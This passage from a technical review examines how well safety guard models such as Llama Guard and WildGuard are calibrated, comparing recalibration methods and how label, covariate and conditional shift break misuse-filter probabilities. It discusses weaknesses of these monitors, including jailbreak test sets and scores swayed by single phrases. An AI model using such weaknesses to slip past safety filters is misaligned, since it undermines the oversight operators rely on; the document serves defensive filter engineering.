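Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, add that a model trained only on the verdict word can rely on short fragments of text. They tested this on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, by showing the guard each prompt a tenth at a time. The scores of ordinary guard models often jumped from low to near certainty when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in the first Llama Guard, which gave a misuse score of 0.25 to a blank space and 0.82 to the single word "unsafe".

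Scores crowd most heavily at 0 and 1 in guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined one that judges text and images and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. The reasoning has probably settled the answer before the model reaches the verdict word, so the score is a poor measure of how doubtful the case was. Averaging verdicts over several runs would not help much either, because only 2.5% of the verdicts on text changed when Na resampled the reasoning.

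### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues' 2024 study, the starting point for this research, covers nine guard models. All nine can judge responses, and six can also judge prompts. The study measures calibration with the confidence version of expected calibration error (ECE), using 15 bins. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. On the WildGuardMix prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

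The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The prompts from SimpleSafetyTests and from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models, are all harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on either set.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks came from HarmBench and included some generated by automated methods such as GCG and AutoDAN. ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% across the six models tested on these prompts, and from 12.1% to 30.8% across all nine models on the responses to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary prompts than the responses do from ordinary responses. The length of the attacks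 does not explain the errors, because the three Llama Guard models had a higher ECE on the shortest attacks than on the longest.

WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the jailbreak prompts, 34.9%, and an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are harmful.) An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to this kind of ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, because the gap in an overconfident bin is never larger than the bin's error rate. So if the ECE and F1 score describe the same predictions, at least 21 of the 34.9 points come from correct verdicts that had too little confidence.

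The same calculation works for Llama Guard 2 on SimpleSafetyTests. It missed 8% of the prompts but had an ECE of 26.5%, so at least 18 points come from correct "unsafe" verdicts with low confidence. In both cases the misuse scores were too low, which leads to overconfident "safe" verdicts on missed attacks and underconfident "unsafe" verdicts on detected ones. This is partly because every item in the data is harmful, so any score below 1 counts as too low.

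Calibration on responses also depended on which language model wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala. These figures come from only 62 and 59 answers, so chance may account for some of the gap. On answers from GPT-4, every guard model had an ECE of zero. The attacks had failed against GPT-4, and its refusals were easy to classify.

### Three partial corrections

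Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave the guard model unchanged. The descriptions below use z for the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit.

- Temperature scaling replaces z with z/T. Liu and colleagues fitted T for each model on XSTest and used it on all the other datasets.
- Contextual calibration replaces z with z − z₀, where z₀ is the model's logit difference for an input without content, in this case a blank space. It needs no labels.
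- Batch calibration also subtracts a constant from z, but calculates it from the model's average score over a batch of unlabelled items. Liu and colleagues used each whole test set as the batch.

Contextual calibration changes some models' scores much more than others', depending on how each model scores a blank space. WildGuard gives a blank space a misuse score of 0.005, so the correction multiplies the odds of misuse by 199, and a prompt with a score of 0.02 moves to 0.80. The permissive version of Aegis Guard, another of the nine models, gives a blank space a score of 0.47, so the correction raises the odds by only 13%. Its average ECE on prompts went from 22.0% to 21.8%.

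The table averages the ECE over all the models that can do each task. (Some of the jailbreak averages differ from the published ones, which do not match the figures for the individual models.)

| Correction | Ordinary prompts | Ordinary responses | Jailbreak prompts | Jailbreak responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 21.3% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% | 49.1% | 18.1% |
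| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% | 43.9% | 24.6% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% | 54.2% | 17.9% |

None of the three methods comes close to fixing the miscalibration. Temperature scaling has the most consistent gains, but they are small, and the figure for ordinary prompts slightly overstates the gain because it includes XSTest. Temperature scaling also worsened the calibration of some models. The ECE of MD-Judge, which was not overconfident before scaling, rose on all four response datasets, from an average of 11.4% to 14.5%.

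Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on ordinary prompts for five of the six models, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts. The exception was WildGuard, whose average rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. Its ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two datasets with only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe. The correction raises all of WildGuard's misuse scores, so its effect on ECE depends heavily on the share of test prompts that are harmful. An operator whose traffic is almost all benign should expect a result closer to the one on OpenAI's dataset.

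Batch calibration treats a high average score as model bias, even when the batch is full of misuse. Suppose every prompt in a batch is harmful and scores 0.95. The correction divides the odds by 19, and every score becomes 0.5. WildGuard's ECE on SimpleSafetyTests rose from 4.4% to 25.2% in this way. Ordinary traffic would produce the opposite error. If nearly all requests are benign and the average score is 0.01, the correction raises a score of 0.01 to 0.5.

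The source of the calibration set clearly affected how well temperature scaling worked. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest's 450 prompts, Llama Guard 3's ECE on the WildGuardMix prompts fell only from 20.5% to 20.4%. When they fitted it on 100 examples from WildGuardMix, the same source as the test data, ECE fell to 16.4%.

Liu and colleagues did not test histogram binning, isotonic regression or Platt scaling, which fits both a slope and a shift to labelled data. They did not report AUROC, but none of their three corrections could have changed it within a dataset, since all three preserve the ranking of the items.

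### Newer guard models

Lek and colleagues measured 13 guard models in 2026, including their own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in the text instead of predicting a verdict word. It estimates how likely the hidden words would be if the text were unsafe, and how likely if it were safe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods takes the place of z. Because hidden words from anywhere in the text contribute to this difference, a single suspicious phrase has less influence on the score.

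The table shows six of the 13 models. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, measures ranking. AUPRC and F1 are averages over six benchmarks. ECE and log-loss also include a seventh, PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts that look suspicious.

| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
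| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.91 | 0.82 | 11.8% | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 13.8% | 0.48 |

Qwen3Guard ranked items best but had the highest ECE of these six. Llama Guard 3 had the second-lowest ECE of all 13, though it ranked items only moderately well. LLaDA-Guard did well on both, with the lowest ECE at 8.75%. Much of its lead over WildGuard comes from PHTest. Without that benchmark, LLaDA-Guard averages 7.7% and WildGuard 8.8%.

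Llama Guard 4 has a log-loss of 1.69, more than twice the 0.69 of a model that gives every item a probability of 0.5. It classifies most items correctly, so its high log-loss must come from a minority of wrong answers with scores very close to 0 or 1. Its ECE of 12.7% is unremarkable because ECE barely changes whether a wrong answer has a probability of 0.99 or 0.999999.

Lek and colleagues compared only raw scores. An operator with labelled data can improve Qwen3Guard's calibration afterwards, but recalibrating a model does little for its ranking. LLaDA-Guard's lower ECE is therefore most valuable to operators without a suitable calibration set. It is an open question whether LLaDA-Guard would keep this lead if every model had a fitted temperature.

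*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. With one benchmark on moral judgments excluded, the guard models had lower ECEs, ranging from 7.6% for Aegis Guard to 17.8% for ShieldGemma 9B, against an average of 20.5% for the general models. Aegis Guard and WildGuard had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks named after them. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

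Hu tested temperature scaling on the general models but not the guard models. It worked far better than in Liu and colleagues' study, cutting ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. One reason is that Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the two sets had the same mix of benchmarks. The general models' logits were also extreme, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.9999 becomes 0.74.

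Recalibration was least successful for Llama-3.1-8B, whose ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%. This model flagged 85% of the benign items, and temperature scaling does not remove those false alarms. Platt scaling could lower all the scores, but Hu did not test it.

Na obtained a better result with ResponseGuard, a guard model that gives its verdict in a single pass without written reasoning. Its ECE fell from 4.3% to 1.5% after recalibration with one fitted temperature. The scores also helped select items for review. When the half of the items with the lowest confidence was set aside, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

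### Binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on harm scores

None of these guard-model studies tested histogram binning. The closest evidence comes from *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025), which applied five recalibration methods (histogram binning, Platt scaling, isotonic regression, scaling-binning and the newer Meta-Cal) to six pretrained hate-speech classifiers on 14 datasets. It measured utility, the value of the resulting decisions given set penalties for misses and false alarms. It repeated the test with 11 ratios between these penalties, which put the best threshold on a calibrated probability anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99.

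Of the five methods, isotonic regression improved utility the most and was at least ten times as fast as the others. Histogram binning is at a disadvantage in such a test whenever the best threshold falls inside one of its wide bins.

ECE was a very poor predictor of how much a classifier would gain from recalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues explain why with a formula for the cost of miscalibration. If items with a given score have a true misuse rate of c, and the best threshold is t, the extra cost per item is

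(C_miss + C_alarm) × |c − t|

when the score and the true rate lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and zero otherwise. With the earlier costs of 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, t is about 0.048. Suppose a group of items scores 0.02 but has a true misuse rate of 0.10. The filter passes them, at an extra cost of 21 × 0.052 = 1.1 per item. Another group scores 0.6 with a true rate of 0.9. That is a much larger calibration error, but it costs nothing, because the filter blocks the items either way. An estimate based on this formula predicted the gains from isotonic regression well, with an r² of 0.88.

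The formula also means that an operator can get the same benefit by moving the threshold on the raw score, provided the true misuse rate never falls as the score rises. Finding the right threshold takes the same labelled data as recalibration.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found larger gains than recalibration gave when they retrained the classifier's last layer, or added decision trees that used both the score and the classifier's internal representation of the text. Because these methods use the text as well as the score, they can address the grouping loss, which is the variation in true misuse rates among items with the same score. Suppose a group of items with the same score has a misuse rate of 0.05, but half of them are certainly benign and the other half have a rate of 0.10. With the same penalties for errors as before, blocking the whole group gives an average penalty of 0.95 per item,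 and passing it gives 1. A method that could tell the halves apart would pass the first and block the second, for an average of 0.45. No recalibration map can tell them apart, because it uses only the score. The best of the tree methods took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

A guard model's judgement of a response can change with the prompt that precedes it. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asked the models to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. A safe refusal of a harmful request can therefore get the same score as a harmful response, and recalibration will give both the same probability.

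Two smaller tests are closer to AI safety but give weaker evidence about which method to choose. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a safety layer for AI agents that use tools. The layer combines fixed rules with a risk score for each plan. With 60 calibration examples, Platt scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.013, the lowest ECE of the methods. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score, 0.038 against 0.041. The developers chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression might overfit such a small set. That is a sensible reason, but the two methods' results are too close to show which is better. The layer also uses the score only at thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75, so calibration near those values matters more than average calibration over all plans.

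*Gate AI* (2026) reports that isotonic regression lowered the ECE of a detector for attacks on language models from 0.0081 to 0.0016. The Brier score fell only from 0.0158 to 0.0153, so there was little miscalibration to correct, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from items that the detector cannot separate. An ECE this low is easy to get if the test items include those used to fit the calibration map.

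### Binning scores that are tied

Equal-mass binning assumes that the scores can be put in order. If a guard model gives a score of exactly 0 to 9,000 of 10,000 calibration items, eight of the nine edges between ten equal-mass bins fall among identical scores. Some programs drop the repeated edges and return fewer bins, while others cut the list by position and put items with the same score in different bins.

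Gupta and Ramdas's remedy of adding a tiny random number to each score makes the bin edges well defined and keeps their guarantee. But it would split the 9,000 items at random into nine bins, each with about ten misuse items, though the counts would typically range from about 5 to 15 by chance. A new request with a score of 0 would then get a probability between roughly 0.005 and 0.015, depending on its random number. If the filter sends everything above 0.01 to a human reviewer, the random number would determine which of these requests are reviewed. Merging all items with the same score into one bin avoids this and gives a more precise estimate, 0.010 with a standard error of 0.001. Isotonic regression should likewise start by combining tied items into a single block.

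When scores crowd into a few equal-width bins, other bins may have no calibration examples. The operator then needs a rule for new items whose scores fall in those empty bins, such as merging each one with a neighbour.

Ties at the top of the score range are the more serious problem for a filter. Na found that the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate when the false-positive rate had to stay at 1%. This would happen if, for example, 10% of benign items scored exactly 1, because the filter could then block only a random tenth of the items with that score and would catch only a tenth of the misuse among them. Binning cannot rank these tied items.

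Some ties result only from rounding, and the logits may still preserve the order. Logit differences of 8 and 12 correspond to scores of 0.9997 and 0.999994, which both round to 1.000 at three decimals. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds every probability above about 0.998 to 1. Misuse scores stored in this format therefore lose their order near 1, where the filter acts, but keep it near 0, where it matters less.

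An operator can avoid much of this by storing the logit difference and binning on that. Temperature scaling needs the logits in any case, because a score of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, which stays infinite at any temperature. Some ties will remain, because bfloat16 stores logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 1/8. The operator may also want to check on labelled data whether the misuse rate rises between a difference of 8 and one of 12, because the extra digits may carry no information about harm if the model's reasoning has already fixed the verdict.

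Some commercial models don't provide access to their logits. For one of these, GPT-5.4-mini, Hu could record only the verdict and the model's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. This score has at most ten levels for each verdict, so most items are tied. On the six general models, Hu could compare the stated confidence with the confidence calculated from the logits. The stated confidence had a lower ECE for all six, but it was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Temperature scaling on the logits gave a lower ECE than the stated confidence for five of the six models, without worsening the ranking.

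An operator can also recalibrate the scores of a commercial moderation service, even if they are not probabilities, because histogram binning and isotonic regression work with any numerical score. The operator needs labelled examples scored by the same version of the service. If the service rounds its scores, recalibration cannot recover the original order of examples that were rounded to the same score.

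## How shift breaks a fitted map, and what can be corrected in principle

A recalibration map records how often items with each score were misuse in the calibration set. Its probabilities stay accurate only while those rates stay the same. Three kinds of change can upset them:

- Label shift changes the base rate, while misuse and benign requests each keep the same character. For example, a group of attackers may start sending twice as many of the same attacks.
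- Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs, while the chance that any given input is misuse stays the same. A filter that starts to cover a coding tool will see more code, for instance.
- Conditional shift changes the chance that a given input is misuse. This can happen because the provider rewrites its policy, or because attackers adopt a phrasing that only ordinary users had used before.

### Label shift leaves the ranking alone

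Wu and Resnick (2024) explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* why label shift does not affect the ranking. A classifier's score depends only on the input, so if the distributions of misuse and benign inputs each stay the same, so do the distributions of their scores. The detection rate is calculated only over misuse inputs and the false-positive rate only over benign ones, so neither depends on the proportion of misuse. Label shift therefore leaves the ROC curve and the AUROC unchanged, whether or not the scores are binned.

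The probabilities do change. Suppose a bin receives a share D of all misuse and a share F of all benign items, and the base rate is π. The odds of misuse in the bin are then

odds = (D / F) × π / (1 − π).

Label shift changes only π, so

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

Suppose a calibration set is half misuse, as many benchmarks are, and one bin has a misuse rate of 0.90. The base odds are 1 and the odds in the bin are 9. If only 0.5% of deployed traffic is misuse, the base odds fall to 1/199 and the odds in the bin to 9/199, which is a probability of 0.043. With the earlier costs for misses, false alarms and human review, a filter still using 0.90 would block every request in the bin without review, although 96% are now benign. At 0.043, the requests should go to a reviewer.

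Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove that this correction is exact for bin values. The raw scores need not be calibrated, and the items in a bin need not be alike, because the derivation uses only the shares D and F. For Platt scaling, the same correction adds a constant to b, here ln(1/199), or about −5.3. Temperature scaling has no additive term like b, so it cannot make the correction.

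| Rate in the bin when half the items are misuse | Rate when 5% are misuse | Rate when 0.5% are misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.043 |
| 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The last column shows that the correction can turn a small error in a high rate into a large one. Rates of 0.98 and 0.99 on the calibration set become 0.20 and 0.33 in deployment. Suppose a bin holds 1,000 calibration examples, 990 of them misuse. The exact 95% range for its rate is 0.982 to 0.995 before the correction and 0.21 to 0.51 after it. The range widens because the corrected estimate depends mainly on the number of benign examples in the bin, and there are only ten.

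Podkopaev and Ramdas bound this effect using a weight for each class, its new share divided by its old one. Here the weights are 0.01 for misuse and 1.99 for benign items, a ratio of 199. The correction can multiply the error in a bin's value by at most twice that ratio, and errors in the estimated weights add to the result. The correction never changes a bin value of exactly 0 or 1. If isotonic regression gives the top block a probability of 1 when its true rate is 0.99, the corrected probability is still 1, but it should be 0.33.

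### Finding the new base rate

The correction needs the new base rate, which an operator can estimate from unlabelled traffic if the shift really is label shift. The older of the two main approaches uses the filter's error rates. If a filter has a detection rate of D and a false-positive rate of F, it flags a share πD + (1 − π)F of the traffic. Solving for π gives

π = (share flagged − F) / (D − F).

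If a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it flags 1.445% of traffic, the implied base rate of misuse is 0.5%. This estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate when misuse is rare, because false alarms make up most of what the filter flags. If the false-positive rate has risen unnoticed to 1.2%, the filter will flag 1.64% of traffic, and the same calculation will give a base rate of 0.72%, about 45% too high.

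The other approach is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the steps:

1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
2. Correct every item's probability for the current estimate, using the odds formula.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over the new traffic, and make this average the new estimate.
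4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a calibration set is half misuse and has two equal bins, with misuse rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The true base rate then falls to 10%, which puts 18% of the traffic in the upper bin. Averaging the original bin rates over this traffic gives a first estimate of the base rate, 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.244. Correcting the bin rates for that estimate and averaging again gives 0.162, and the next two rounds give 0.132 and 0.117. The estimates converge to the true base rate of 0.10.

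*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that EM combined with a suitable recalibration map has outperformed the error-rate methods in experiments. But *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM is sure to find the true base rate only if the classifier is fully calibrated on the old data. Temperature scaling is a poor way to prepare a classifier for EM. The 2019 paper found that after temperature scaling, average predictions did not match the class proportions, even on data from the same source as the calibration set. It recommends adding a separate constant for each class, as Platt scaling does with b. Histogram binning also avoids the problem, since its average prediction on the calibration set matches the share of misuse there.

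Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tried EM on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of possible answers. Nobody outside the company knows what base rates those probabilities reflect, so they used the model's average prediction on unlabelled data from before the shift. An operator using a third-party guard model faces much the same problem. EM adjusts for a change in the base rate but does not correct existing miscalibration, and Jev's confidence ECE on a hate-speech dataset was 27.9% before any shift. Under simulated label shifts, EM lowered this error by only 1.8 percentage points on average, while recalibration with labels from before the shift lowered it much further.

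### Old bins and a few new labels

An operator who can label some of the new traffic may not need to fit the bins again. Sun and colleagues propose a two-stage method. The first stage fits equal-mass bins on a large labelled set from the old traffic. The second uses a small labelled sample of the new traffic only to estimate the base rate, then applies the odds correction to the old bin values. For the second stage, the operator needs the old map and the old base rate, but not the old data.

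The two-stage method needs fewer new labels because they have to determine only one number instead of one for every bin. To reach a recalibration risk of ε (the average squared error defined earlier), fitting new bins takes a number of new labels proportional to ε^(−3/2). The two-stage method takes a number proportional to 1/ε, provided there are enough old labels. For a typical error of 0.01, ε is 0.0001, so ignoring constants, fitting new bins takes a million new labels and the two-stage method takes 10,000.

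Sun and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the base rate fell from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones.

| Method | Calibration risk | Sharpness risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins fitted on the old labels, no correction | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Bins fitted on the new labels | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Raw scores with the odds correction | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Two-stage method | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

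Fitting on the new labels alone was worse than leaving the old bins uncorrected, because 100 labels allow only a few wide bins. Applying the odds correction to the raw scores also did badly, because those scores were not calibrated.

The method is less attractive when misuse is very rare. The guarantee requires at least (27/q) × ln(16/δ) new labels, where q is the new share of the rarer class. For a base rate of 0.5% and δ = 0.05, that is about 31,000. A sample of 100 would often contain no misuse, and the corrected map would then give every request a probability of zero. The bound also multiplies the risk left over from the first stage by 90 in the simulated shift and by about 40,000 in a shift from 50% to 0.5%. The same problem appears in the table of bin values, where small errors near 1 became large ones. It is therefore better to fit the original bins on data with a base rate fairly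 close to that of deployed traffic.

### Covariate shift changes the mix inside a bin

Under covariate shift, the misuse rate at a given score can change even though each input keeps its chance of being misuse. Wu and Resnick show that this is because different inputs can get the same score, and the mix of inputs with that score can change.

Suppose a bin contains two kinds of request, chemistry questions with a misuse rate of 10% and malware questions with a rate of 50%. If three quarters of the bin are chemistry questions, its misuse rate is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 20%. If traffic changes so that three quarters are malware questions, the rate rises to 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 40%, but the map still returns 0.20. This looks like conditional shift to someone who sees only scores and labels, because the misuse rate at a given score has changed.

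Shift can also worsen the ranking. Say the next bin up contains only one kind of request, with a misuse rate of 30%. Before the shift, the two bins are in the right order, at 20% and 30%. Afterwards, the lower-scoring bin's rate is 40%, so a filter with its threshold between the two bins blocks the safer requests. The detection rate and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can also rise or fall.

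A bin is safe from this only if all its items have the same chance of being misuse. Variation in that chance within a bin is the grouping loss mentioned earlier. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) show in *Beyond calibration* how to estimate a lower bound on it. They divide items with similar scores into regions of the input space, such as clusters of similar texts, and compare the rates of positives between regions. An operator can run the same check on a calibration set before any shift occurs. If the chemistry and malware questions in one bin have rates of 10% and 50%, the bin's value depends on the proportion of each, which may change.

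Wide bins add to the grouping loss because they also combine items with different scores. The earlier bin returned 0.2 because half its items had scores with a true rate of 0.1 and half had higher scores with a true rate of 0.3. If the higher-scoring items later make up 90% of the bin, its true rate becomes 0.28, even though the rate at each score has not changed. A well-fitted Platt curve would still be right. Histogram binning is therefore vulnerable to one kind of covariate shift that smooth curves can withstand.

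### Reweighting the calibration set

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, the old labels are still usable. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how common input x is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. Gupta and colleagues analyse a version of histogram binning in which each calibration example counts w(x) times:

bin value = Σ w(x) y / Σ w(x),

where both sums run over the calibration examples in the bin, and y is 1 for misuse and 0 for benign.

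In the example, chemistry questions fell from three quarters of the bin to one quarter, so their weight is 1/3. Malware questions rose from one quarter to three quarters, so their weight is 3. These weights are correct if the bin's share of all traffic has not changed. Out of 1,000 calibration examples, 750 are chemistry questions (75 misuse) and 250 are malware questions (125 misuse). The weighted value is (75/3 + 125 × 3) / (750/3 + 250 × 3) = 400/1,000, which is the correct 40%.

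Gupta and colleagues prove that reweighting the bins works under either of two conditions. If w is known and lies between two positive limits L and U, the reweighted bins have a distribution-free error bound for any sample size above a minimum. If w is unknown but an estimate of it converges to the truth as unlabelled data accumulate, the error goes to zero, but there is no bound for a given sample. They call the problem hopeless if w is unknown and unrestricted.

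Reweighting reduces precision because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate a bin. The error bound grows with (U/L)², which is 81 when the weights run from L = 1/3 to U = 3. Matching the bound for unshifted data would take 81², or about 6,600, times as many labels. The actual loss of precision is usually much smaller. In the example, the 1,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 430 unweighted ones, by a standard formula for effective sample size.

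The weights must depend on the input, not just the score. All the requests in a narrow bin have nearly the same score, so weights computed from scores would treat the chemistry and malware questions alike and leave the bin at 20%. For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas expect covariate shift to be harder to handle than label shift. Label shift with two classes requires one number, the new base rate, but covariate shift requires a ratio for every possible text. Reweighting cannot help with a new type of attack, because the calibration set has no examples of it to count more heavily and the ratio is not finite.

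### Calibrating within groups

The operator could also prepare for changes in the mix. If the map gave chemistry questions 0.1 and malware questions 0.5, both values would stay right whatever the proportions. Multicalibration extends this idea to many overlapping groups. It requires that, within each group, a fraction p of the items given probability p are misuse.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe an algorithm based on histogram binning:

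1. Round the predictions to a grid of values.
2. For every combination of a group and a predicted value, compute the gap between the prediction and the observed frequency.
3. Find the combination whose squared gap, times its share of the data, is largest. Move its predictions by the size of the gap and round them again.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

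Correcting one group may worsen calibration for another that shares some of the same items, but each correction lowers the total squared error enough that the process stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds, where α is the tolerance.

Text has no ready-made groups, so Detommaso and colleagues create them both by clustering prompt embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They were estimating whether a model's answer was correct. For a misuse filter, one might ask whether a prompt contains code or describes a fictional scene.

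Kim and colleagues proved a theorem on how multicalibration protects against covariate shift, and *HappyMap* (2023) extends it. The operator chooses a class of possible density ratios in advance and makes the predictor multicalibrated for it. On any new population, the predictor then estimates averages, such as the share of misuse, about as well as the best reweighting from that class, without any data from that population. The estimate is good if the true ratio is in the class. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a related result and cites experiments in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as reweighting, and often better.

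Multicalibration protects only against changes that the chosen groups can describe. If a new jailbreak changes the mix within the group "prompts containing code", the values for that group become wrong again. Multicalibration also needs many labels. With 20 groups and ten predicted values there are 200 combinations, but a random calibration set of 10,000 requests at a base rate of 0.5% contains only about 50 misuse examples. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the algorithm tends to overfit when combinations contain few examples. To reduce this, they correct all the items in a group whose predictions are above or below a given value, so that each correction uses more examples.

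### Conditional shift requires new labels

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 requests a week for a sample phishing email. All of them score 0.9, and 900 come from fraudsters. Then companies start using such emails in security training. The filter still gets 1,000 of these requests a week, in the same words, so the unlabelled traffic is unchanged, but only 100 now come from fraudsters. The true misuse rate among these requests has fallen from 90% to 10%. The filter's AUROC has also fallen, because most of these high-scoring requests are now benign.

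This limit applies to every method that uses only old labels and new unlabelled traffic. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can work out its accuracy on new data only if the old data, the new inputs and some assumption about the shift together determine the new relation between inputs and labels. No method can therefore work for every kind of shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example like the phishing requests, in which two populations differ only in how their inputs are labelled. More old labels or unlabelled traffic will not distinguish them.

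Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return every plausible label, so an unclear request might get both "misuse" and "benign". They construct two populations that look identical without labels but need different thresholds. A rule that includes the right label often enough in both populations must return unnecessary labels in one of them, and they calculate how many. A safety filter using such a rule would flag many benign requests in case they have become dangerous.

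New labels can solve the problem, but Han and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, old data cannot reduce the number needed. The number of new labels needed to set a threshold to within ε grows as 1/ε², even with unlimited old labels. A cruder guarantee needs fewer labels. To be 95% sure that the thresholds include the right label for at least 95% of each class, their procedure needs at least 86 new examples of misuse and 86 of benign requests. At a base rate of 0.5%, finding 86 misuse examples in random traffic takes about 17,000 labels.

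Multicalibration can in theory also correct for conditional shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that the groups must then depend on the outcome as well as the input, and must be able to describe every change that could occur. An operator would have to list in advance the ways harmless phrasings might become harmful. That may be possible for a planned policy change, but attackers will probably find ways that are not on the list.

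### Two estimates from the same traffic

The operator sees the distribution of scores change but does not know which kind of shift caused it. Wu and Resnick examine this problem for prevalence estimation, the task of estimating the share of positives in unlabelled data. One method is to assume that the calibration curve is stable, so that each score keeps its misuse rate, and add up the calibrated probabilities. Another is to assume label shift, so that misuse and benign items each keep their distribution of scores, and find the base rate that best reproduces the observed scores.

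Assuming a stable calibration curve can lead to a very different conclusion from assuming label shift. Suppose a filter's high-scoring bin receives 1% of traffic with a misuse rate of 40%, and the other 99% has a rate of about 0.1%, so the base rate is about 0.5%. The high bin's share of traffic then doubles to 2%. If the calibration curve is stable, the high bin's misuse rate is still 40% and the base rate has risen to about 0.9%. If the shift is label shift, the base rate must have risen to about 1.8% to account for the extra traffic in the high bin, and about 70% of the requests there are now misuse.

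The opposite happens when high scores become rarer. If the high bin's share falls to 0.5%, a stable curve implies a base rate of 0.3%. Under label shift, benign requests alone would put 0.6% of traffic in the bin, so the estimate is negative and the operator has to round it up to zero. The estimated base rate changes by more than the bin's share under label shift, and by less under a stable curve. A stable curve also can't give an estimate outside its own range. If the curve runs from 20% to 60%, the estimated base rate can't be 70%.

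Wu and Resnick measured the cost of a wrong assumption in simulations with a strong and a weak classifier.

| What was really stable | Classifier | True share of positives | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
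| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

A strong classifier limits the damage. When scores nearly determine the label, there is little room for the two assumptions to disagree.

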